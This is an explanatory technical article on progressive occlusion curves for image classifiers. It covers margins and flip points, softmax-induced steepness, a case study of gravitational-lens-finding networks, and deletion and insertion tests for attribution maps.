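# Progressive occlusion curves: finding where a vision model's decision changes

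## How an occlusion curve is built and read

An occlusion curve plots a vision model's output against how much of a feature an experimenter has removed from the input. The feature may be an object, part of an object, a property such as colour, or the whole picture. The leftmost point shows the model's output for the original image. The experimenter then hides, blurs or edits away more and more of the feature, runs the model again at each step, and plots each new output further to the right. Often the output barely changes for a while and then drops steeply. Researchers build these curves to find where the output drops, and so how much of the feature the model can lose before its decision changes.

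The simplest model to work with is an image classifier, a program (nowadays nearly always a neural network) that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the n logits into n positive numbers that add up to 1:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

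Here z₁ is the logit of the first class and p₁ is its probability, and likewise for the other classes. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A single logit therefore means little on its own. If greying out half a photograph lowers every logit by 2, the target class's logit falls but the model's prediction stays the same. The margin avoids this problem because it is the target class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so any common constant cancels. The model predicts the target class when the margin is positive and another class when it is negative, and a margin of zero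 is a tie.

### A patch that moves and a patch that grows

Occlusion experiments on image classifiers go back at least to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether a network was locating the object in a picture or just using the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the top label, which was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square and "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but left the ball in view.

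Such an experiment produces a sliding-patch occlusion map, in which the patch changes position but not size. In a very small example from The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*, the experimenter blanks out one cell of a 3×3 grid at a time on a photograph of a doberman. Blanking out the top-centre cell lowers the model's confidence the most, from 95% to 67%. Finer maps require more runs of the model. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) moved a 29×29-pixel patch three pixels at a time over a 224×224 image, which gives a 66×66 map and takes 4,356 runs for one picture. The paper also warns that researchers often choose the patch's size, step and colour by rule of thumb, and that other choices can change the map radically.

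In the doberman example, hiding any one of the nine cells doesn't change the decision, because a class with 67% of the probability must still be the top class. The map doesn't show how much more would have to be hidden to change it. Occlusion maps also cannot capture regions that matter together but little individually, a limitation listed in the Alan Turing Institute's short guide to the method, *Occlusion Sensitivity*. If either ear is enough for the model to recognise the dog, hiding one ear at a time makes both look irrelevant.

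An occlusion curve keeps the patch in one place and varies how much it covers. The patch might start as a dot on the dog's nose and grow until it covers the head. This takes tens of runs, compared with thousands for a fine map, but it tests only one feature and one way of growing the patch.

### The recipe

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which output of the model to watch, and how to summarise the results as an influence for each feature. An occlusion curve needs the first two. It mostly does without the third, since the plot keeps the output at every level. In practice the steps are these:

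1. Choose the feature and mark out where it is in the image.
2. Choose the kind of removal and the number that measures it. This number is the degree of removal, *a*, and it usually runs from 0 (untouched) to 1 (gone). Each mask should contain the one before it, so that a larger *a* always means fewer of the original pixels. The order in which the pixels go is a choice too, and it can move the whole curve.
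3. Choose the filling, meaning whatever takes the place of the removed pixels: black, the mean colour, blur, noise or generated content. The curve depends on this choice as well.
4. Choose the target score. Usually it is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact image. Where the model gives access to its logits, record those too.
5. Run the model at a grid of levels that includes both ends. Eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, make a reasonable first pass.
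6. Plot the results, find where the margin changes sign, and run extra levels there.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong, because numbers from two curves are comparable only if the horizontal axes measure the same thing. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) covered the object that a question was about with a grey rectangle at five levels. The rectangle's sides grew with the square root of the level, so that its area grew in proportion to the level. If the sides had grown in proportion to the level instead, the same model on the same images would have produced a differently shaped curve. For example, if the score collapses while the hidden share of the area goes from 0.317 to 0.683, a stretch of 0.37, the same collapse measured by side length runs from 0.563 to 0.826, a stretch of 0.26.

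### Flip point, cut-off, steepest point and width

The flip point is the level of removal at which the model's decision changes. The term comes from the study of decision boundaries. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) uses it for an input at which a network's two outputs, which add up to 1, each equal 1/2. For more classes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, require that two classes have equal softmax outputs and that no other class has a greater one. Their flip point is an image, while on an occlusion curve it is the level of removal at which the increasingly damaged image reaches such a tie and the target's margin crosses zero.

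Many people instead report the occlusion level at which the target score passes a fixed cut-off such as 0.5. With two classes, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the level at which the decision changes, but with more classes it usually doesn't. When two classes tie for first place, each has at most half the probability, and less than half if any other class has a nonzero probability. A target score that starts above 0.5 therefore falls below it before the decision changes, sometimes long before.

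In an example with ten classes, suppose the target's margin over its strongest rival is 6 − 12*a*, and each of the other eight classes has a logit 0.5 below that rival's. The target's probability starts at 0.986 and falls to 0.5 at *a* = 0.35, but the model keeps predicting the target until *a* = 0.5, where the target's probability is 0.15. Someone who took 0.35 as the flip point would mistake a loss of confidence for a change of answer. The gap between these two points can be even larger on ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train many classifiers, because its standard version has 1,000 classes.

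Cut-offs can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) points out that when abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, a pass/fail score can jump from 0 to 1 while the quantity beneath it changes smoothly. Zhao recommends plotting a continuous score where one exists. The same advice applies to occlusion curves, because if each result for a single image is plotted only as "right" or "wrong" against the degree of removal, any change appears as a step, even if the model's response changes gradually.

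The steepest point is the level at which the target score falls fastest. In the ten-class example it lies at 0.35, well before the flip. Unlike the flip, it is also defined for curves that involve no single decision, such as accuracy over a whole set of images. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026), which presents a model that estimates object orientation, reports a sharp drop in accuracy once more than roughly half of the object is hidden. That drop is an average over the whole set, so it doesn't show that individual images may fail much earlier or later.

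The last measure is the transition width, the span of removal over which the target score falls from 90% to 10% of its full range. A probability can run from 0 to 1, so these levels are 0.9 and 0.1. A curve that starts at 0.7 never passes 0.9, so its width has to be measured against the curve's own highest and lowest scores, and any paper reporting that width has to say so.

### Why an even loss of evidence can look like a step

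Softmax alone is often enough to produce a narrow transition, even if no crucial detail disappeared at that point. With two classes, the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. Suppose that each pixel removed lowers the margin by the same amount, so that it falls linearly as m = 6 − 12*a*. Suppose also that a second model behaves identically except that its margins are five times larger.

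| Removed fraction *a* | Margin, first model | Probability | Margin, second model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 30 | above 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.95 | 15 | above 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.23 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | −3 | 0.05 | −15 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | −6 | 0.002 | −30 | below 0.001 |

The probability is 0.9 when the margin is ln 9, about 2.2, and 0.1 when the margin is −2.2. The drop from 0.9 to 0.1 takes 4.4/12 = 0.37 of the range in the first model and 4.4/60 = 0.07 in the second. Both models flip at 0.5 and lose evidence at a constant rate, but the second curve falls much more steeply. On a grid with steps of 0.1, it would appear as two flat lines with a single point between them.

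The cause is the slope of the softmax function. For two classes, the slope of the probability equals the slope of the margin times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.0025 when p is 0.998, so the same loss of evidence moves the probability a hundred times as much at the flip point as at the start. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of text models that return probabilities without generating text, illustrates the effect with two redundant cues. Removing one might lower the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), considerably, from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

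The plot should therefore show the margin as well as the probability. If the margin falls in a straight line while the probability drops sharply, the sharp drop comes from softmax and doesn't mark a special feature. If the margin also drops sharply, the network's response to the image changed abruptly at that level of occlusion.

Cliffs of the second kind do occur. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random ImageNet photographs, scaled their brightness from zero up to the original, and plotted the softmax score of the top class. For most of the photographs, the score had already levelled off at a fifth of the original brightness. An experimenter dimming one of these photographs could therefore remove four fifths of its brightness with little effect, and the score would collapse as the rest was removed. To see whether softmax was responsible, they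 also plotted the logit of the top class and the outputs of the intermediate layers, and these flattened too, perhaps because a dim photograph keeps its outlines. They plotted a single logit rather than a margin, so a shift common to all classes could have affected that result, but the intermediate layers also suggest that softmax was not solely responsible.

Flat stretches like these are also a reason to draw the whole curve. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats saturation, the flattening of a model's output around an input, as a weakness of every purely local method. The slope at the intact image is then close to zero, so a researcher who measured only that slope would conclude that the feature hardly matters.

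*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes whether explanations in general should start from logits or from probabilities as still debated. Lerma and Lucas mostly favour probabilities, but make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish near saturation. Delaunay tried log-odds in place of probabilities and found no consistent gain on natural text. The switch helped where either of two cues was enough for the decision and hurt where the model needed both. The choice matters little for an occlusion curve, because logits and probabilities can be drawn as two lines on the same plot.

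Some commercial services return only probabilities. With two classes, the log-odds equal the margin, up to rounding. Delaunay clips probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 to keep the logarithm finite, which limits the log-odds to about ±9.2. The curve for the second model in the table would therefore look flat until the margin had fallen from 30 to 9.2. With more than two classes, the log-odds compare the target with all the other classes combined. They reach zero when the target's probability is 0.5, which need not be the flip point, as the ten-class example showed. In this case, the margin can be calculated as the log of the ratio between the top two probabilities, if the service returns both.

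### Narrowing down the flip point, and missing it

A grid with steps of 0.1 can only place the flip between two neighbouring levels. Bisection locates it more precisely with few extra runs. The experimenter runs the model halfway between a level with a positive margin and a level with a negative one, keeps the half whose ends have margins of opposite sign, and repeats. Once the margins at both ends are known, seven further runs narrow an interval of length 1 to 1/128, whereas an even grid that fine takes 129 runs. On a 224×224 image, 1/128 of the area is 392 pixels. About sixteen runs would narrow the interval to two masks that differ by a single pixel.

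This works as long as the margin crosses zero only once. Suppose it crosses at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so that the model switches away from the target class, back to it, and away again. Bisection starts with a positive margin at 0 and a negative one at 1. The margin at the first midpoint, 0.5, is positive, so the procedure discards everything to the left and converges on 0.8, missing the first change at 0.2. With two crossings, the margin has the same sign at both ends, so bisection cannot start.

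Repeated crossings are common enough to matter. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a small network to tell ships from planes and followed its output along straight lines between pairs of images. On 11% of the lines between two correctly classified ships, the output left the "ship" class somewhere along the way. The images on these lines are blends, which differ from occlusions, but a search that checked only the two ends would have missed all of these departures. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary choose their grid spacing from a bound on how fast the network's output can change, so that the output is close to linear between neighbouring points. For large networks, such bounds tend to be too loose to help much, so the practical substitute is to halve the step and check for new crossings.

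Removal can also raise a score. In one of the photographs that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, blacking out areas to the left of a reflex camera and above it raised the score for "reflex camera" from 0.9938 to 0.9966. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes images in which painting out one seal raised a detector's confidence in another. The most common reason is that the removed pixels supported a rival class, which is easy to see in the margin. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a widely used kind of heatmap, proposes looking for such regions and uses a picture of a cat and a dog as its example. A mask that spread over the dog first and the cat afterwards could raise the score for "cat" and then lower it.

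Rises in confidence were common in Muhamath's masking test of a model that answers questions about pictures. Over 176 image-question pairs, accuracy fell from 64% with the object visible to 36% with it fully covered. But the model's confidence in its answer rose at 307 of the 704 steps, and 92% of the sequences contained at least one rise. This is partly because confidence was measured for whatever answer the model gave at each level, so it could recover once the model had settled on a wrong one. The score of a fixed target class would not recover for that reason. Muhamath also suggests that a partial mask may remove distractions or leave the model to guess from language patterns.

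Some of the rises are noise. When Muhamath put masks of the same size elsewhere in the picture, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points and average confidence hardly changed, yet confidence rose at 53% of the steps, close to the 50% expected by chance. Small fluctuations in a flat part of the curve are therefore not evidence of anything, and a rise deserves attention only if it is large compared with the fluctuations that an irrelevant mask of the same size produces.

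It is safer to keep the coarse grid over the whole range, bisect every interval where the margin changes sign, and report all the crossings. With eleven grid runs and four more per crossing, this locates each detected crossing to within 0.1/16, or about 0.006. It can still miss two crossings that fall between neighbouring grid levels.

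## A growing disk over images of gravitational lenses

In a strong gravitational lens, the gravity of a foreground galaxy bends the light of a more distant galaxy almost directly behind it. A picture of a lens typically shows a reddish elliptical galaxy surrounded by a bluish arc, a ring or several small images, all distorted views of the more distant galaxy. The radius of the ring, called the Einstein radius, is often between 1 and 3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

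Fewer than one galaxy in a thousand is a strong lens, so astronomers use neural networks to pick out candidates. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2022) examines two networks that had helped to find about 500 good candidates in images from the Dark Energy Survey. Both were trained on simulated lenses, made by adding the light of a synthetic background galaxy to a real picture of an elliptical galaxy.

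The networks were trained on different non-lens images. Network A's were elliptical galaxies without the added light, so only that light could separate the two classes. Network B's were random objects from the survey, including ellipticals, spirals, mergers and stars. For B, a large elliptical galaxy was therefore some evidence of a lens, but B also had to learn to tell arcs from spiral arms.

### The disk test

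Jacobs and colleagues covered the centre of each image with a disk of zero-valued pixels and increased its radius from 0 to 35 pixels. The images were 100 pixels wide, and each pixel spanned 0.263 arcseconds. As the disk grew, it hid the foreground galaxy first and then the arcs.

The measurements come from Sensie, a software tool that applies a chosen change to every image in a test set at a series of strengths. At each strength, Sensie runs the network and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the correct class's score. This gives one occlusion curve for the whole test set. With only two classes, the network's decision on an image flips when the correct class's score crosses 0.5.

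Network A's mean score for simulated lenses was still 0.85 when the disk had a radius of 0.9 arcseconds, but fell to 0.12 at 2 arcseconds. Network A rejected most of the lenses by 1.5 arcseconds, and network B at just over 1 arcsecond. The scores of non-lenses did not fall at any radius.

The transition width for network A is therefore a little over 1.1 arcseconds, or about four pixels. The disk covers only 0.4% of the image at 0.9 arcseconds and 1.8% at 2 arcseconds, compared with 38% at its largest. If Jacobs and colleagues had increased the hidden area in ten equal steps, nearly the whole drop would have happened within the first step.

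B's scores may have fallen sooner because B relied partly on the elliptical galaxy, which the disk hides first. Or B may have needed more evidence of any kind before it reported a lens, which would fit its behaviour in the noise test described below. The disk test can't separate these explanations because it never hides the arcs while leaving the galaxy in view.

The flat curves for non-lenses show that a blank disk doesn't by itself make either network classify an image as a lens. But a blank disk might lower the lens score of any image, whether or not the disk hides an arc. Non-lenses can't reveal this because their lens scores are already close to zero.

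### The ring test

Jacobs and colleagues also blanked out a narrow ring and varied its radius from 0 to 50 pixels. A ring with a radius of 1.3 arcseconds had the largest effect, reducing what they call "accuracy" on lenses to about 75%, though the plots show mean scores. The drop exceeded 10% for radii from 0.5 to 1.7 arcseconds, and non-lens scores again hardly changed.

The paper gives the ring's width as five pixels in one place and three in another. Three fits better, because the paper also says that the ring at 1.3 arcseconds hid everything between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds. The quoted radius is therefore the ring's inner edge, so a disk and a ring "at 1.3 arcseconds" hide completely different pixels.

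The ring test helps with the worry about blank pixels, because their position clearly mattered more than their number. A three-pixel ring that starts 20 pixels from the centre blanks out more than three times as many pixels as the ring at 1.3 arcseconds, but it lowered lens scores less.

A ring hides one zone and leaves the rest of the picture in view, so it tests whether the network can do without that zone. Because a growing disk removes evidence cumulatively, each point on its curve depends on everything inside that radius.

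If intact lenses score close to 1, the published numbers imply that hiding the inner 0.9 arcseconds lowered network A's score by about 0.15, and hiding any single ring lowered it by at most about 0.25. Two rings cover the zone from 0.9 to 2.1 arcseconds. If these losses simply added up, a disk of 2 arcseconds would lower the score by at most 0.65, but it lowered the score by 0.88.

Redundancy could explain the difference, if the network can recognise a lens as long as enough of the arc is visible. But softmax could also produce it, because the same drop in margin lowers the score more when the classes are nearly tied. The margins for individual images would help distinguish these explanations, but they can't be recovered from a mean score, because its log-odds generally differ from the mean of the images' log-odds.

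*Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning* (Wilde, Serjeant and colleagues, 2022) provides some independent evidence for redundancy. Wilde and colleagues slid a 4×4-pixel mask over 200×200-pixel images and recorded the lens score at each position. In confidently classified single lenses, the score usually fell when the mask covered part of an arc or ring. But for a real system with two large rings, the map of scores did not trace the rings. One explanation they offer is that no single small mask mattered much because the network could use the uncovered parts. A mask that grew along the ring would test this directly.

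*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, takes the work of Jacobs and colleagues as a sign that lens finders may be using non-physical features. The ring test does little to support this, since the networks responded most where the arcs usually are. Jacobs and colleagues found better evidence in another test, where scores fell when the simulated images were sharper than those used in training. A sharper image of a lens should be easier to recognise, so the networks probably relied too much on the blur in their training images.

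### Where the information lies

Jacobs and colleagues also used the disk curve to estimate where network A gets its information. They conclude that about 85% of it lies within 1 arcsecond of the centre, but their results suggest the opposite, because the mean score was still 0.85 with most of that area hidden.

If the drop in score measures the information removed, the disk removed roughly 15% by 0.9 arcseconds and 88% by 2 arcseconds. This is consistent with the figure caption, which puts 90% of the relevant information within 2 arcseconds. The 85% in the text looks like a slip that gives the score remaining at 0.9 arcseconds as the share lost. The ring test also fits the caption better than the text, since the most damaging ring lay entirely outside 1.3 arcseconds.

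Even the corrected figure is hard to interpret as a share of information, because shares should add up to a whole and the losses from the disk and the rings don't. Hiding the centre also shows only how well the network does with the outer part of the picture. Testing how well it does with the centre alone would require hiding everything else.

The curve also doesn't measure how much information the pixels contain for some other network. *Convolutional Neural Networks for classifying galaxy mergers* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, because it trained a separate network on each of several masked versions of the same galaxy images. Masking the faint features lowered performance by only 2–3%. A network trained on masked images can learn to use whatever is left, whereas Jacobs and colleagues covered parts of the images only after their networks had been trained with those parts visible.

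They also compared the disk curve with Grad-CAM heatmaps of two lenses and concluded that the important region is smaller than the area the heatmaps highlight. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose. Grad-CAM maps have low resolution, which spreads out the highlighted area. Each map also describes a single image, while the disk curve is an average over a test set.

### What is left at the end of a curve

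A network still gives a score when the evidence for a lens is gone, and the far end of an occlusion curve shows which class it defaults to. The two networks' defaults differed most in the noise test. Jacobs and colleagues scaled the images to a standard deviation of 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 30, which lowered the typical signal-to-noise ratio per pixel from 20 to about 0.5.

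As the noise increased, network A's mean score drifted towards 0.5 for both lenses and non-lenses. Network B's moved towards "no lens" for both, so its scores for real non-lenses became even more certain. Jacobs and colleagues prefer B's behaviour because lenses are rare. In noisy images, B should produce fewer false alarms than A, though it will also miss more real lenses.

The difference probably comes from the training images. B's non-lenses were so varied that the main thing they had in common was the lack of an arc. A only had to separate ellipticals with added light from ellipticals without it, and an image full of noise resembles neither.

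But the fallback also depends on how the evidence disappears, as a comparison with the disk and with a blur test shows:

| Removal | A, lenses | A, non-lenses | B, lenses | B, non-lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing disk | Most become "no lens" | Stay "no lens" | Most become "no lens" | Stay "no lens" |
| Noise | Mean near 0.5 | Mean near 0.5 | Become "no lens" | Become more certain "no lens" |
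| Blur | Mean moves to "no lens" | Mean moves to "lens" | Mean moves to "no lens" | Mean near 0.5 |

All three methods damage the arcs, but the resulting images look very different. Network A ended at "no lens" when the disk blanked out the centre and near 0.5 when noise covered everything. With enough blur, it tended to mistake ordinary galaxies for lenses. Network A is therefore not always undecided when it lacks evidence. Experimenters who want to know a model's fallback class should try several ways of removing the evidence and include images from both classes.

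A curve that levels off near 0.5 also has no useful flip point, because small fluctuations can make it cross 0.5 at almost any noise level, or several times.

Jacobs and colleagues note that A's scores for noisy non-lenses varied widely, so some of these images scored well above 0.5 and others well below. A mean of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that each image scored near 0.5. In the most extreme case, half of them would score near 1, as lenses, and the other half near 0, as non-lenses.

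### Mean curves and single images

The disk curve has the same problem. Its smooth fall could mean that the model's output changes gradually for every lens, or that it changes abruptly at a different radius for each one.

The standard deviation can tell these cases apart. Let μ be the mean score at some radius and σ the standard deviation. If every image scores either 0 or 1, then squaring the scores changes nothing, and the variance is

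σ² = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

At μ = 0.5 this gives σ = 0.5, the largest value possible for scores between 0 and 1. If the scores of all images fall together, they are equal at each radius, so σ is always zero.

The mean score is little guide to how individual lenses behave, as two invented test sets show. In the first, each lens's score flips from 1 to 0 at its own radius, and these radii are normally distributed with a mean of 1.42 arcseconds and a standard deviation of 0.50. In the second, all lenses follow the same gradual softmax curve, with a flip point at 1.41 arcseconds. Both reproduce the mean scores that Jacobs and colleagues report for network A at 0.9 and 2 arcseconds.

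| Disk radius (arcseconds) | Mean score in both sets | σ, abrupt flips | Lenses rejected | σ, shared fade | Lenses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | All at a tie |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 57% | 0 | 100% |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 88% | 0 | 100% |

The real curve is probably somewhere in between. Jacobs and colleagues write that network A rejected "the majority" of lenses by 1.5 arcseconds, which suggests that some lenses still passed and that the flip radii therefore varied. We would also expect them to vary with ring size, because a disk of 2 arcseconds hides most of the light from a ring with a radius of 1.2 arcseconds but leaves much of a 2.5-arcsecond ring in view.

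However, the model's decision on a single image is unlikely to flip in one clean step. The atmosphere and the telescope blur the survey's images by about 1 arcsecond, so even a thin arc at 1.3 arcseconds spreads its light over roughly 0.8 to 1.8 arcseconds. The disk would cover that light gradually as its radius grows by several pixels.

The ring test has the same ambiguity. A mean score of 0.75 could occur because a quarter of the lenses flipped, or because every lens lost some of its score and none flipped. The peak at 1.3 arcseconds also partly reflects the sizes of the lenses in the test set. With larger lenses, the same network might well be most sensitive to a larger ring.

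This doesn't conflict with another of their results, that neither network's score depended much on the Einstein radius between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds. That test used unobscured images. A network can recognise small and large rings equally well when they are fully visible and still stop recognising them at different disk radii.

The Einstein radii of the simulated lenses are known, so an experimenter could divide the disk's radius by the Einstein radius of each lens before averaging. If the networks depend mainly on the arcs, the single-image curves should then line up and the averaged curve should become steeper. Plotting the distribution of flip radii across all the images would also help, and it needs no new runs of the network if the experimenter has kept the individual scores.

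Averages over a mixed test set can hide other differences too. *LUMA* (2026), which presents a different lens-finding network, reports that the properties of a lens and its source predict fairly well whether that network will classify the system correctly. The mean score then depends on which kinds of lenses are in the test set, and changing the mix could shift the curve even with the same network.

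### Newer lens finders

Lens searches have grown much larger since 2022. In the first large data release from the Euclid space telescope, five networks scored about 68 million galaxies, and people then inspected the top candidates. Vincken, Lines and colleagues (2026), in *Learning machine learning*, compared how these networks ranked nearly 8,000 lens candidates with different properties. Two networks ranked lenses with large Einstein radii highest, while the other three gave lower rankings to lenses with radii above about 1.5 to 2 arcseconds. Jacobs and colleagues found that their two networks were insensitive to size, but this does not hold for lens finders in general.

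This comparison shows which lenses a network is more likely to find, but not which part of the image it uses. One of the two networks that were more likely to find large lenses also had many smooth, bright elliptical galaxies among its false alarms, and Vincken and colleagues suspect that it uses light from the foreground galaxy. They suggest checking this with Grad-CAM. Covering parts of the image with disks and rings would test it more directly, because a small disk can hide the galaxy's core and leave the arcs visible, while a ring can do the reverse.

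Euclid also provides better images for this test than the Dark Energy Survey does. Its pixels are 0.1 arcseconds wide and its blur in visible light is 0.16 arcseconds, so the arcs overlap less with the galaxy. The drop between 0.9 and 2 arcseconds would span eleven pixels instead of four.

*AstroVink* (2026) reports attention maps for an earlier version of another of the five networks. These maps, which show how strongly the network weights different parts of an image, highlighted arc-like structures in real lenses, but also in ring galaxies, spirals and mergers. The maps alone therefore don't show why the network accepts one arc and rejects another, or how far its score would fall if the arc were missing.

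The choice of non-lens images, which differed between networks A and B, still matters. Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing deep-learning models*, varied the training data of a Euclid network and found that the choice of non-lenses substantially affected its performance. Many of their non-lenses were objects that earlier networks had flagged as lenses and people had then rejected, so they were much harder to tell from lenses than random galaxies. Disk curves for networks trained with different non-lenses could show whether harder examples also make a network rely more on the arcs.

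Such tests would take fairly little compute. A disk that grows one pixel at a time from 0 to 35 takes 36 runs per image, few enough to measure a separate flip radius for thousands of lenses. By comparison, *Galaxy mergers classification using CNNs trained on Sérsic models* (2025) needed three minutes per image to make sliding-patch occlusion maps on a high-end graphics card, and had to limit them to a small sample.

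## Deleting and restoring pixels in order of importance

The disk in the lens experiment always grew outwards from the centre of the image. In an ordinary photograph the object can be anywhere, so experimenters often take the order of removal from an attribution map (also known as a saliency map or heatmap), which scores each pixel by its supposed contribution to one prediction. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first produces a deletion curve, and restoring them first to a blank or blurred picture produces an insertion curve.

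Most people draw these curves to grade the map. They reduce each curve to the area under it and prefer the map with the smaller deletion area or the larger insertion area. The area doesn't show the flip point, and it depends on the model and the filling as well as the quality of the map.

### From flipped pixels to an area

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented a method that passes a network's output score backwards through its layers, giving each pixel a share. To check the shares, they used a network that reads handwritten digits, with white coded as −1 and black as 1. They "flipped" pixels by multiplying them by −1 and tracked the average score of the correct digit over 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The score fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest shares first,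 and very slowly when they began with pixels whose shares were close to zero.

Some of the high-scoring pixels for a three lay in the blank background, and flipping them turned the three into an eight. The empty space on the left of a three is evidence against an eight, and blackening it adds the missing strokes. Pixel flipping can therefore add evidence for a rival class while it removes evidence for the target, and the target's score alone doesn't separate the two effects. Bach and colleagues also expected problems with photographs, because a grey box may hide a flower well but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

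Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They divided each picture into regions of 9×9 pixels and replaced the regions with random colours, starting with the one the map ranked highest. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the picture, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

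AOPC = [(f(x₀) − f(x₀)) + (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L))] / (L + 1), averaged over all images

Here f is the score of the predicted class, x₀ is the intact picture, x₁ is the picture after one replacement, and L is the number of replacements. AOPC is the average drop in the score. If the score starts at 1, AOPC equals 1 minus the average height of the curve, so AOPC is high when the score falls early and steeply.

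Samek and colleagues tested maps on 5,040 images from each of three collections and plotted the results relative to a random order of removal. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three. Maps based on the gradient of the output did worse than the random order on one collection, so a map can look informative but rank pixels poorly by their effect on the model's output.

### The goldfish test

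The version in common use today comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced a method of the same name for making attribution maps. The method dims a picture with thousands of random masks, records the probability of the target class for each, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. Pixels that tend to be visible when the probability is high receive high values. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

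Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate their deletion test with a photograph that the network ResNet50 classifies as "goldfish". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the intact photograph and record the probability of "goldfish".
2. Set the N pixels with the highest map values to zero.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability of "goldfish".
4. Repeat with the next N pixels until every pixel is zero.
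5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

For the same photograph, the insertion test works as follows:

1. Blur the whole photograph and record the probability of "goldfish".
2. Replace the N pixels with the highest map values by their sharp originals.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until the photograph is fully restored.
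5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels restored and calculate the area.

The published pseudocode for insertion uses the intact image's score as the first point, which appears to be a mistake; it should be the blurred image's score. At 224 pixels per step, each curve for a 224×224 image takes 225 runs of the model.

By these measures, a good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area. On the goldfish image, RISE's map had a smaller deletion area than the maps from Grad-CAM and from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered versions of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues then averaged the areas over the ImageNet validation images for ResNet50 and an older network, VGG16. The sliding window in their comparison was a 64×64-pixel patch.

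| Map | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE scored best on both tests with both networks. The deletion test may have favored it slightly, because RISE also builds its maps by darkening pixels. However, the sliding-window method scored worst even though it hides pixels too.

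Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillings for the two tests. In the insertion test, they restored pixels onto a blurred canvas to soften the edges of the restored region. On a plain grey canvas, the region has a sharp outline, and the model may respond to that outline. In their example, the classifier takes an oval region for a balloon. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant value because blur removes too little information. A good classifier can often recover the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains.

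Blurred canvases also raised every method's insertion scores, and constant filling makes the deletion curve fall faster. Both choices make the maps' absolute scores look better, so an area of 0.108 means little without the areas of other maps computed the same way.

### What else makes the curve fall

A steep early fall counts in the map's favor, but it also depends heavily on the model. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better for ResNet50, which they find natural because it is the better classifier. Their numbers support this only for insertion. All four deletion areas are lower, and so nominally better, on VGG16. This is probably because VGG16 starts with less confidence or loses it sooner when a picture is damaged. Either would lower both areas, improving the deletion score and worsening the insertion score even if the maps were equally good.

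Samek and colleagues noticed the same dependence. AOPC and accuracy rose together while they trained a network on small photographs, and they suggested that AOPC might help to judge a network when no correct labels are available. This is reasonable for networks of the same design. But the dependence also means that a high AOPC can reflect a good network, a good map or both.

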